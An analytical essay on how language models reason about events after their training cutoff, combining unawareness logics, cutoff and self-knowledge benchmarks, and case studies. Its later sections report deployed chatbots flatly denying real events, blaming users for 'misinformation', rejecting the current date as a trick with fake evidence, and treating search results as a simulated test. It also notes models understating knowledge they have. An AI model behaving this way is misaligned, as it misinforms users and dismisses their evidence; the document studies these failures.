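*Object-Based Unawareness* (Board and Chung, 2007) starts from the idea that people know facts, but when they are unaware of something, it is usually an object rather than a fact. A legislator who is unaware of a particular loophole can't know that people could use it to get round the law. He may still know that some loopholes exist, because that fact isn't about any particular loophole.

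Their model turns this into two conditions. An agent knows that John is tall if John is tall in every state the agent considers possible and the agent is aware of John. Only the first condition applies to "everyone is tall", since that sentence names nobody. In the published version, *Object-based unawareness: Axioms* (2021), Board and Chung verify that such agents don't violate the usual introspection axioms.

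This suits question (b), about the finance minister. Suppose Orla Venn's successor is Ilse Marrin, a newcomer to politics who doesn't appear in the training data. The table shows what a model with no search tool can do with four sentences.

| Sentence | Person it names | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Orla Venn was finance minister in June | Venn | Know it |
| Whoever is finance minister now is responsible for the budget | Nobody | Know it |
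| The finance minister is now someone I am unaware of | Nobody | Consider it, but not know it without news of a change |
| Ilse Marrin is finance minister | Marrin | Neither know it nor consider it |

To have knowledge under a description is to know something about whoever or whatever fits the description without knowing who or what that is. A model can know something about "whoever now holds this office" without being able to think of Marrin. This is enough to address a letter to "the Minister of Finance" and to search for the current finance minister. But the model needs information about Marrin herself to say whether she is an economist or supports Venn's tax plans.

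Knowledge of the individual is harder to define for a language model than for a person. Board and Chung quote Bertrand Russell, who in 1912 distinguished knowledge of truths from knowledge of things, which he called acquaintance. A model has never met Venn, but it has her name and many statements that it connects with one person. This is probably the most that knowing an individual can mean for a model. If so, the difference between Venn and Marrin becomes a matter of degree once a user mentions Marrin by name, because the model can then refer to Marrin but has hardly any information about her.

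The description may also fit someone well covered in the model's training data. If the interior minister had replaced Venn, the model would have plenty of information about her but would not connect her with her new office. It could even list her as a likely candidate. From its training data alone, the model can't determine whether Venn's successor is a familiar politician or a newcomer, or whether Venn has a successor at all.

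Board and Chung let different things exist in different possible states of the world, and use this to describe the American founders who opposed a Bill of Rights. In their example, a legislator is aware only of freedom of speech. He considers two states possible, one where that is the only right and one where there is another, so he is unsure whether there is a right he is unaware of. If both states contained the same rights, he would have to be certain one way or the other. This approach also suits an AI model whose training has ended, because some of the states it should consider contain agreements and ministers that others lack.

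One of those founders, James Iredell, warned that a list of rights would imply that the government could infringe any right left off it. Similarly, if a model lists the international agreements on undersea cables that it knows of but doesn't date the list, the list suggests that there are no others.

The object-based approach works less well for new kinds of things, because it assumes that agents understand every property and are unaware only of objects that might have it. This causes no problem with Marrin, who is a new person in a familiar role, but the assumption fails for a new type of financial contract. Schipper describes a logic by Sillari in which agents can also be unaware of properties, and in Halpern and Rêgo's logics the missing sentence can be about anything.

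### Evidence from past surprises

These logics show that an agent can consistently believe it is unaware of something, but not that it has any reason to believe this. In *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, Grant and Quiggin (2009) look for a reason in experience.

Grant and Quiggin study games in which players are aware of different moves, and prove that on the standard definitions a player can't believe that there are propositions it is unaware of. Each player treats its own picture of the game as complete and doesn't consider that it may become aware of more later. Halpern and Rêgo avoid this result by letting some states have a richer language than the agent's own. Grant and Quiggin keep the standard definitions and argue that a player can still have inductive support for the claim that such propositions exist, even though those definitions don't allow it to believe the claim.

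They describe two sources of support, a person's own past and other people. Everyone has become aware of possibilities they had not considered, so induction supports the claim that this will continue. A player can also see that others are unaware of some things the player is aware of. If this is true of some people and false of none, induction suggests that it is true of everyone, including the player.

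Schipper recalls not understanding the speakers at economics seminars he attended as an undergraduate at the University of Bonn, though others evidently did. He concluded that he was unaware of many things. This is a more direct way to reach that conclusion than either of Grant and Quiggin's, because he could see that others were aware of more than he was without understanding what they were aware of.

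Grant and Quiggin apply their argument to a firm's owner and a potential buyer. In Schipper's version, the owner is aware only of a possible lawsuit and values a share at $90 on average, while the buyer is aware only of a possible innovation and values it at $110, so both want to trade at $100. If each noticed that the other was unaware of something and asked whether the same might be true of themselves, they would have reason to hesitate. Grant and Quiggin suggest that people may reasonably rule out an action when induction supports the claim that it will have unforeseen consequences, and they conclude that the two would therefore not trade.

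That rule seems too strict for general use. Past experience gives us reason to expect that almost any action will have some unforeseen consequences, and a language model that followed the rule would refuse nearly every question about the present.

The argument from past experience is also weaker for a language model than for a person. A model has no record of earlier conversations in which a user told it something new, unless the software supplies notes. Within one conversation, though, a mention of the Halden accord can be new information that makes it more likely there are other things the model doesn't know.

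The argument from other people is much stronger, because the training data are full of examples. People writing in 2018 didn't mention COVID-19 and had no idea they were leaving it out. Older language models are an even closer comparison. A model trained on text about them can learn that they lacked information about events after their training cutoffs, and it has no good reason to assume it is an exception.

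Even so, this kind of induction supports only a very general conclusion. It applies equally well the day after the training cutoff and two years later, and it doesn't show whether the model is missing a recent fact, such as the appointment of a new minister, or an older one, such as a theorem.

### The argument from the clock

A language model can also make an argument that most people never need, by comparing the date its information ends with today's date. For the model in the example, the premises are as follows.

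1. The training data contain nothing, or almost nothing, from after June 2026.
2. Today is 5 December 2026.
3. In any period of five months, new people come to public notice and governments sign new agreements, and nobody could have identified all of these beforehand.
4. The context window doesn't contain information about all of them.

These premises imply that there are people and agreements the model is unaware of. This conclusion has the form K(∃x ¬A(x)), so it is consistent with KU introspection. It is more informative than the conclusion from past surprises because the model also learns roughly when the missing things appeared and what kinds of things they are, and can infer that a longer gap means more of them.

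The argument still depends on induction, because the evidence for premise 3 is that earlier five-month periods were like this. But this induction is about how the world changes, and a model can do it without remembering any surprises of its own, because its training data contain records of decades of elections, resignations and treaties.

Premise 3 is safe because it covers the whole world, but the conclusion can't simply be applied to a particular office. Suppose a hundred finance ministers each have a one in ten chance of leaving within five months, independently of one another. The chance that all of them stay is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. A model should be almost certain that some finance minister has left, but 90 per cent confident that any particular one has not. Given the clock, the model has good reason to qualify its answer about Venn, but no reason to say that she has left.

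The argument fails if the date is missing. Premises 1, 3 and 4 are compatible with today being 1 July, when there would be very little new to be unaware of. The model then has to consider both states with important new things and states without them, which Halpern and Rêgo's revised logic can describe. The usual delay of weeks or months between a model's cutoff and its release gives it a minimum gap, but it still can't tell whether the actual gap is two months or two years.

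The argument also fails if the model is given the date but doesn't believe it. If the system prompt gives the date as 5 December, but the model treats this as a mistake or as part of a story and assumes that it is still June, it will consider only states in which nothing new has happened. Board and Chung (2022), in *Object-Based Unawareness: Theory and Applications*, say that agents are "living in denial" if they believe, perhaps incorrectly, that there is nothing they are unaware of, and "living in paranoia" if they believe, perhaps incorrectly, that there is something. A model that thinks it is June is living in denial about recent events, even if it reasons well from what it believes. Reminding it how often ministers resign would do little good, because its mistake is about the date.

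A mistake about the cutoff causes similar problems. If the model placed its cutoff at the end of October, it would assume it was missing only events from the last five weeks. It would then treat having no memory of a September accord as evidence that no government had signed one. Only experiments can show how often real models get both dates right.

A model may accept all four premises and still not use them. In Board and Chung's model, every agent is automatically aware of the sentence "there is something I am unaware of", because the sentence names no particular thing. Halpern and Rêgo doubt that this is reasonable in many applications, and it is doubtful for language models too, if awareness means taking something into account. A model may state the whole argument when a user asks about its training cutoff, and still address a letter to Orla Venn because there was nothing about dates in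 the request.

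## How well language models know where their knowledge ends

The argument from the clock works only if a model can estimate its training cutoff and today's date roughly correctly. Those dates indicate how much the model may be missing, but not whether a particular name, such as "the Halden accord", is new to it. To determine that, the model must also recognise which names and facts it has information about. Researchers have tested all three abilities, mostly on models that now have successors.

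### Stated, self-reported and effective cutoffs

A stated cutoff usually describes what went into training. It takes a test to find out what the model retained.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) developed an early test for a model's effective cutoff and applied it to openly available models of the time, such as Pythia, Falcon and RedPajama. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better, so low perplexity suggests that the model saw that text, or something close to it, in training. They took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

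Three models trained on a dataset called the Pile had an effective cutoff of about March 2020, the date of that dataset's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's effective cutoff was in 2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found two causes for this gap. Much of the training text comes from web crawls, which are automated downloads of huge numbers of pages, and new crawls contained a lot of old material. The software that removes duplicates also missed many near-duplicates, so older versions of an article remained alongside the latest one. Ai2, the institute that develops the open Olmo models, adds that a model may therefore treat stale information on a topic as current.

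The last few months before a cutoff are also thinly covered, because people have not finished writing about them. Suppose people write 100 pages about an event in the month it happens and 20 more in each later month. Data collected through June 2026 would contain 100 pages about an event in June 2026 and 340 about a similar event in June 2025. These figures are invented, but the pattern is probably common. It would make the training data seem to the model to end earlier than they do.

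In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) compared the different kinds of cutoff across 35 models. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, draft about 8,400 questions from news reports. They then selected by hand 1,713 questions about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. They told the tested models to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the scores dropped abruptly. The researchers also asked each model for its own cutoff. The table gives the results for six of the models, all of which now have successors.

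| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Dates of drops in score | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
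| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |

The benchmark found at least one drop for 34 of the 35 models. The self-reported cutoff was earlier than the last drop for 20 of these models and later for nine. Sparse text about the final months may explain some of the early answers, but it can hardly explain GPT-OSS-120B's, which was two years too early. That model answered September 2021, the stated cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may have learned the date from text by or about earlier models.

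A correct self-report doesn't necessarily come from a model's memory either. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, note that the standard prompts for two smaller Llama 3 models contain a line giving the cutoff as December 2023. If Llama-3.3-70B's prompt has the same line, the model only had to repeat the date.

A model's behaviour can show where its knowledge ends more accurately than the cutoff date it states. Claude Sonnet 4 put its cutoff at April 2024, but it declined 47 per cent of questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024, and 95 per cent of questions about later events. Its refusals evidently depended partly on whether it had information about an event, even though it named the wrong date. GPT-OSS-120B still answered most questions about events after the point where its accuracy dropped, mostly incorrectly.

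A model that declines a question may still have learned the answer. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they changed the system prompt to say that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the stated cutoff, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The model may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. Still, the example suggests that what a model is told about its cutoff can affect which facts it states.

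### Knowing a fact and claiming to know it

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested whether models can tell which individual facts they know. Their benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026. These are month-end share prices of 50 large companies, Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, and monthly economic figures such as inflation. Each fact appears in four multiple-choice prompts. The prompts for inflation in June 2023 work as follows.

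- **Value:** The model chooses between 3.0, 3.4, 3.2 and 2.8 per cent.
- **Recall:** The model has to recall the figure. Each of the four values appears twice, once with the claim "I know this value" and once as a guess.
- **Predict:** The model has to predict the figure. Each value again appears twice, once as an outcome the model already knows and once as a prediction of an unknown outcome.
- **Dated prediction:** This is the same as the predict prompt, except that it tells the model to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and to answer as it would on that date.

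Repeating the previous month's figure is often a good guess, so Qian and colleagues measured knowledge only on numerical facts for which that strategy fails. They also corrected for the Federal Reserve leaving rates unchanged in most months. This left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27 per cent. The table shows results for the four largest models tested, none of them the newest from its developer.

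| Model | Controlled facts answered correctly | All facts the model claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

The first two columns cover different sets of facts, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of how much a model understates what it knows. The last two columns are more informative. All four models did better on facts they claimed to know than on facts they said they didn't, so their claims contain some information. But GPT-5 was still right on 61 per cent of the facts it said it didn't know.

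GPT-5 is much better at locating the end of its knowledge than at telling which earlier facts it knows. Its accuracy and how often it claimed to know a fact both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff of September 2024. It claimed to know almost none of the 231 controlled facts from after that quarter. It said it didn't know 46 per cent of the earlier controlled facts, yet it picked the right value for three quarters of those.

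Some of this underconfidence is reasonable. The largest gap was for share prices, where GPT-5 answered 59 per cent of questions correctly but claimed to know the answers to 5 per cent. Picking a price out of four is easier than recalling it, and a person with a vague feeling that Intel closed at $55.51 could honestly say that she didn't know. But being right three times out of four is far better than guessing. A well-calibrated model would give the figure and say that it is probably right, but the test did not offer that option.

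Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake. Its accuracy fell to about chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed to know facts from up to the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, claimed to know about 70 per cent of the facts but scored only 36 to 37 per cent.

Pęzik and colleagues placed the drops for Llama-3.3-70B in February and September 2023, about two years later than Qian and colleagues did. The two results are compatible because an effective cutoff depends on the kind of fact tested. Pęzik and colleagues used news stories covered by an average of ten outlets, whereas one month's exchange rate probably appears in far fewer texts. A model might therefore be right that it knows the news from 2022 but wrong that it knows that year's financial figures.

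Dated prompts can easily change how often a model claims prior knowledge. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, the share of answers claiming prior knowledge fell from 39 to 1 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 per cent. GPT-5 "predicted" Intel's closing price for January 2021 to the cent, but its answer denied any knowledge of the outcome. Llama-3.3-70B's claims fell from 63 per cent to zero with no loss of accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims instead rose from 37 to 46 per cent.

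The models were told to answer as they would have on the earlier date, so in dropping the claims they were partly following the instruction. But the stored facts remained and still determined the answers. A model that says "I don't know what happened after May" may be describing its role in the conversation rather than the contents of its weights.

### Two ideas of the current year

A model's weights can contain a default assumption about today's date, though not the date itself. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this assumption in two ways and found that the results diverge when one tries to change them.

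Van Adrichem and colleagues' indirect test uses verb tense. A model will probably continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "will". They went through the years in order and took the first one in which past-tense verbs were less likely than present or future ones. That year is the present implied by the model's verb tenses. Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, including versions of Pythia, OLMo2 and Llama 3, it differed from the end of the training data by about ten months on average. Estimates from Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method were off by 2.7 years for the same models.

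The direct test is to ask a model for the current year in ten different wordings. After pretraining alone, OLMo2-1B gave an average answer of 2011, with a spread of 15 years between wordings. After the first step of post-training, it answered 2023 every time, the year its training data end. Van Adrichem and colleagues then repeated this step with altered data. When they removed every example containing a year, the model settled on 2021. When they added 200 to every year, it answered 2223. So a model learns to name a current year mainly in post-training, while its use of tense comes from the much larger body of text in pretraining.

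In both tests, a model with no date in its prompt treats the present as roughly the time its training data end. It therefore has no reason to infer that time has passed and that it may be missing later events.

The two answers also seem to come from different processes inside the model. A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises through a series of layers. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found that a single direction in the year's activations controls tense. When they copied the value along this direction from a sentence about one year into a sentence about another, the tense of the predicted verb changed to match. The process resembles how models recall a fact such as a person's profession, with the year in place of the person and the tense in place of the profession.

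The researchers found no pattern as clear for the direct question. They switched off small parts of the model in turn to see which affected the answer. The parts that mattered for "What is the date today?" differed from those for "Current year:". The most influential position was often the first token of the prompt, even if that token had nothing to do with time.

This difference matters because developers usually put the date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues completed the sentence "The current year is" with every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B post-trained on such prompts gave the right year in 94.6 per cent of cases. The year implied by its verb tenses matched the prompt in only 1.7 per cent of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030. For example, the model could give the current year as 1950 and still write about 1980 in the past tense.

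Larger models did better, but not consistently. The table shows how often the year in the prompt changed each answer for some newer models.

| Model | Names the year in the prompt | Uses tense to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Other methods also failed to change both answers together. Van Adrichem and colleagues changed the year implied by the model's verb tenses by editing its weights, but the model still gave the old year when asked. Edits aimed at the stated year didn't change the tenses.

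Most of the years in this test were absurd, so a model's failure to write as if it were 1950 doesn't show that it would fail to handle a gap of five months. The test also covers only verbs after a year, in models much smaller than the leading ones. But it shows that a model can give the right date when asked and still not apply it to everything it writes. A model might read "5 December 2026" in its system prompt, repeat it correctly, and still address a letter to Orla Venn as if it were June. It may also reject the date altogether, as Google's Gemini 3 did.

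Dates in prompts also affect answers in ways that have little to do with reasoning about time. Zahran and colleagues gave six models with 3 to 24 billion parameters the same questions on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions, and changed only the date in the prompt. For pairs of dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong. Gains and losses largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy changed by only about two percentage points. Moving the date by a single day flipped 4.3 per cent of answers, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once. Most of the effect is therefore probably sensitivity to any small change, so a different answer under a new date doesn't show that the model has considered how much time has passed.

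### Recognising a name

The third ability is recognising whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of it in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, each active on only a few inputs. They tested the model on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

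Some features were active mainly at the end of known names, and others mainly at the end of unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues then strengthened these features. The chat version of the model declined almost every question about unknown entities when they strengthened the unknown-entity feature. When they strengthened the known-entity feature, it invented facts about a nonexistent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Because they had found the features in the version without post-training, they suggested that post-training had repurposed an existing recognition mechanism.

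A later test casts doubt on how much the model relies on these particular features. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, confirmed that both features distinguish known from unknown names. Pushing the unknown-entity feature far beyond any value it reaches by itself raised the share of declined questions from 33 to 79 per cent. But when they set it near the top of its normal range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

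Che and Li also paired questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones. The model declined questions about unknown names 28 percentage points more often. Copying the feature's value from an unknown name to a known one reproduced only 12 per cent of this difference, which was within the range of chance. They then tried a broader direction in the activations, based on the average difference between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying it reproduced 89 per cent of the difference, but removing it eliminated only 7 per cent. In Gemma, copying it reproduced 27 per cent and removing it eliminated 61 per cent. Both models carry information about whether a name is familiar, and this information can affect whether they answer. It remains unclear how they normally use it, and neither model is recent.

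Recognition also depends on which name is used. Che and Li asked Gemma about the same things under common names and rare aliases, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for one video game. Gemma was 11 percentage points more accurate with the common names. A model can therefore fail to retrieve facts it has stored under another name. This would matter if, for example, an agreement became known by a nickname after the cutoff.

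Models differ greatly in what they write about unfamiliar names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports on NameRank, a benchmark that asks a panel of models about people and projects of varying fame. It divides the panel into models that often answer "unknown" for obscure names and models that always produce a confident biography. These biographies can be fluent and still contain nothing true about the person.

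Whether a model admits ignorance also depends on the kind of question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports a test with invented names and 15 relations between a subject and an answer. A relation is linear if one fixed linear operation turns a model's internal representation of the subject into its representation of the answer. Models were more likely to make up an answer when the relation was closer to linear, possibly because such an operation produces a plausible answer for any name, though the experiments did not test for a cause. If so, a model might admit ignorance about one property of the Halden accord and make up an answer about another.

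Even perfect recognition of names would help with only some post-cutoff events. It could show that a model has no information about the Halden accord, but not whether the accord is new, obscure or made up. It might do harm with Orla Venn, because her name is very familiar and a mechanism that makes models answer when they recognise a name would encourage a confident reply about her office. Nothing about her name would reveal that her job has changed.

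### Surprise in models trained on old texts

Models trained only on historical texts let researchers study post-cutoff events over decades instead of months. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on about 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They gave it short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, each with its year, and measured how low a probability the model assigned to the text. This measure, often called surprise, is the same idea as perplexity, adjusted for text length.

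For TypewriterLM and two other historical models, average surprise began to rise shortly before the cutoff and stayed higher for later events. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model whose training data probably covered nearly all of the events, surprise stayed flat or fell slightly. The rise may have started before the cutoff because the training data covered the last years sparsely, but averages over whole decades are too coarse to confirm this.

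Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, found a similar pattern in a larger model, talkie, trained on text from before 1931. They measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 event descriptions from a *New York Times* feature. Surprise rose after the cutoff, most of all for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This may be because events of the 1930s still involved mostly familiar kinds of things, while later descriptions mention kinds of things that didn't exist in 1930. In this report's terms, the later descriptions would contain more unnamed entities whose concept is also missing. However, changes in vocabulary and style could have the same effect, and some later information had leaked into the training data, including some details of the Second World War.

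Surprise could in principle help a model recognize that a text describes something from after its cutoff. But the curves are averages over many events, and a single ordinary event, such as a minister's resignation, might not stand out. Because the curves level off, surprise also doesn't reliably indicate when an event happened, since talkie may be as surprised by an event from 1970 as by one from 2010. Most importantly, a model can only be surprised by events that a text describes, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it notices when it is missing events nobody has mentioned.

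### From separate abilities to awareness of unawareness

To know that there are things it is unaware of, a model has to combine these abilities, and errors in one can distort the conclusion. Grok-4 placed its cutoff at October 2023, about 13 months before its scores dropped. If a user had told it the date in December 2025, it would have inferred a gap of 26 months instead of the real gap of about 13. That mistake would make it too cautious about facts it knows. Llama-3.3-70B's mistake about financial figures is more dangerous, because it makes missing memories look like evidence that nothing happened.

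Both dates are easy to supply in a system prompt, and the better models can then repeat them correctly. From these dates, a model can infer that it is missing something, which is the general part of awareness of unawareness. Many models can also recognise, though unreliably, that they have no information about a new name once someone mentions it. The evidence is weakest that models can allow for changes nobody has mentioned. None of these studies tested this directly, for instance by asking for a letter to a minister who has since resigned, and the results on verb tense give reason to doubt that stating the date is enough.

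## Why models deny events they have not heard of

When a user describes a post-cutoff event, the user has already raised the possibility that it happened, so the model only needs to say that it can't settle the matter from memory. But some deployed models have told users that real events did not happen, and at least one continued to do so after receiving good evidence.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

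On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Shortly before 9 am Eastern that day, Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes the magazine at length, Wired used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also asked Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers.

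ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." It then listed what it said had really happened, including recent tensions between the two countries, and stated that Maduro was still in power. It blamed the user's confusion on things like "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". It suggested that any claims to the contrary came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

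The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a stated cutoff of September 2024, about 15 months before the raid. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, attributes the problem to the software's unreliable decisions about when to search rather than to this gap. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January. Republic World (2026) also tested several chatbots at about that time and found most of them accurate.

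That explains why ChatGPT didn't have the news, but not why it denied the event. Marcus sees the failure as typical of language models, which he describes as inevitably stuck in the past. A model without a search tool is stuck in the past, but it doesn't have to deny what has happened since. It could say that it has no information from the past year and can't tell whether the event happened.

Perplexity's answer shows that fresher information isn't enough to prevent denials. Its information apparently ran to late 2025, so it was weeks out of date at most. But the raid was only hours old, and even a record that ended on New Year's Eve would have missed it.

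### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In the other well-known case, a model denied the current date. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. BusinessGhana reports that the model's pretraining data stopped in 2024 and that it kept answering that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy told it the correct date and showed it news articles, images and search results, Gemini 3 responded that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" that supposedly proved the images were false.

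Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he did, Gemini 3 confirmed the date and the headlines he had shown it, and apologised. He thought he might have been using an earlier version with an out-of-date system prompt, so his experience may not be typical of the released product. But other users saw similar reasoning for months afterwards.

Gemini 3's mistake was broader than ChatGPT's denial of a single event, because a model that rejects the current year has a reason to reject every report of events after its cutoff.

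### An argument from missing records

None of these answers spelled out the reasoning behind the denial, but ChatGPT's makes sense as the conclusion of a short argument:

1. If the United States had captured Maduro, I would have a record of it.
2. I have no record of it.
3. So the United States has not captured Maduro.

The argument is logically valid and its second premise is true, but its first premise is false. A model whose training data end in September 2024 has no record of a raid in January 2026, whether or not the raid took place.

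This argument is a reconstruction, and a model may deny an event without reasoning this way. For example, it may have learned in post-training to debunk wild claims. Still, ChatGPT's list of "what actually has happened" fits the argument well, because the answer treated the listed events as the only ones that had happened. GPT-4o's reply to Paleka and colleagues, that there was no public record of a meeting between Biden and Xi in 2023, also fits.

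Computer scientists call this pattern the closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter described in 1978. A database using it treats any basic statement it can't derive from its contents as false. If an airline's timetable shows no flight from Oslo to Lima on Tuesdays, the booking system treats that flight as nonexistent, so the airline doesn't have to list all the flights it doesn't offer. Under the opposite convention, the open-world assumption, a missing entry means only that the answer is unknown.

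The closed-world assumption is reasonable when someone keeps the record complete, and only for the period the record covers. A summer timetable that lists no Tuesday flight is good evidence that there is none in July, but not that there is none in November.

Reiter also pointed out that the assumption can lead to contradictions. Suppose a database contains the statement "A or B" but neither A nor B separately. It can't derive either one, so it treats both as false, which contradicts "A or B". A language model that reasons this way about recent events has the same problem. In the earlier example of a hundred finance ministers, the model can infer that at least one has almost certainly left office since June. But it has no record of any particular departure, so it would deny each one, and together those denials imply that nobody has left.

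People use the argument from missing records too, often with good reason. If a stranger says that an earthquake destroyed Lisbon last year, it is sensible to think "I would have heard". The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has examined when this kind of reasoning justifies a belief. Roughly, it does when some sources reliably find and publish news of that kind, they have had enough time to do so, and the person is likely to come across what they publish. Someone who has just spent a month in the mountains without a phone can still dismiss the story about last year's earthquake, but not one about an earthquake last week.

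A model without a search tool cannot look up what happened after its training cutoff. News organisations reported Maduro's capture within hours, but their reports could not change the model's weights. The same model could safely have denied that the United States captured Maduro in 2019, because its training data would have included many reports of such an event.

### What a missing record is worth

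Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much difference a missing record should make. Let *p* be the probability the model would give the event before checking its memory, and let *m* be the chance that the event would leave no record in the model's training data if it had happened. An event that did not happen will almost always leave no record, so we can treat that as certain. Then:

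P(event, given no record) = *p* × *m* / (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the model starts with a 5 per cent probability that an event happened, and the chance *m* that such an event would have left no record is only 1 per cent. The formula gives 0.0005 / 0.9505, or about 0.05 per cent. The missing record makes the event about a hundred times less likely, so a flat "no" is a fair summary. For a post-cutoff event, *m* is 100 per cent, so the formula gives 0.05 / 1 and the probability stays at 5 per cent.

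The table shows some other cases. The values of *m* are only illustrative.

| Kind of event | Chance of no record if it happened | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, years before the cutoff | 1% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Less prominent, years before the cutoff | 10% | 0.5% | 9% |
| In the last weeks before the cutoff | 50% | 2.6% | 33% |
| After the cutoff | 100% | 5% | 50% |

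ChatGPT's denial may also have reflected how rarely foreign troops capture a sitting president. But the starting probability already accounts for that rarity, and the event's absence from the training data is no reason to lower it further.

A model often doesn't know when a supposed event took place. Suppose the model in our example, whose knowledge ends in June 2026, gives the Halden accord a 50 per cent chance of existing when a user mentions it. Suppose also that, if the accord exists, there is a 60 per cent chance that governments signed it before the cutoff, in which case it almost certainly left a record, and a 40 per cent chance that they signed it later. Then *m* is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 1, or 40.6 per cent, and finding no record lowers the probability that the accord exists from 50 to 29 per cent.

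So the missing record is evidence that the accord doesn't exist, but it is far too weak to justify a denial. It also raises the chance that the accord, if it exists, is newer than the cutoff to 0.4 / 0.406, or more than 98 per cent. If a model has never heard of something that ought to be famous, it should therefore think that the thing is either new or not real. An obscure agreement could also be old, because it might easily have left no record.

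A mistake about the date can make *m* wrong. A model with no date in its prompt may well assume that it is still June 2026. If it does, it will expect to have a record of every famous event, so it will set *m* to about 1 per cent even for a raid that took place this morning, and wrongly conclude that the raid almost certainly did not happen.

### Evidence taken for fiction or forgery

A model that has denied an event may have to explain evidence that it happened. ChatGPT and Perplexity offered an explanation before anyone had shown them evidence, suggesting that the user had fallen for misinformation. CJR argues that this makes the error worse because it may persuade well-informed people that someone has manipulated them.

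In February 2026, a user of Gemini 3 Pro published excerpts from the reasoning the model displays before it answers. Although the model had a search tool and its prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, it treated current information as unreal in response to several ordinary questions.

| The user's question | What the reasoning made of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | News items dated 2026 suggested "alternate reality or satire" |
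| Which language models are at the frontier? | GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real models, were speculation about the future |
| Did the vice president host an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*? | The search results were probably simulated, and the question might be a test |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | The user might want predictions, or the year might be a fictional setting |

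In its reasoning about the third question, the model even treated the date in the prompt as evidence of a test. In its reply to the fourth, it considered whether the system clock was wrong.

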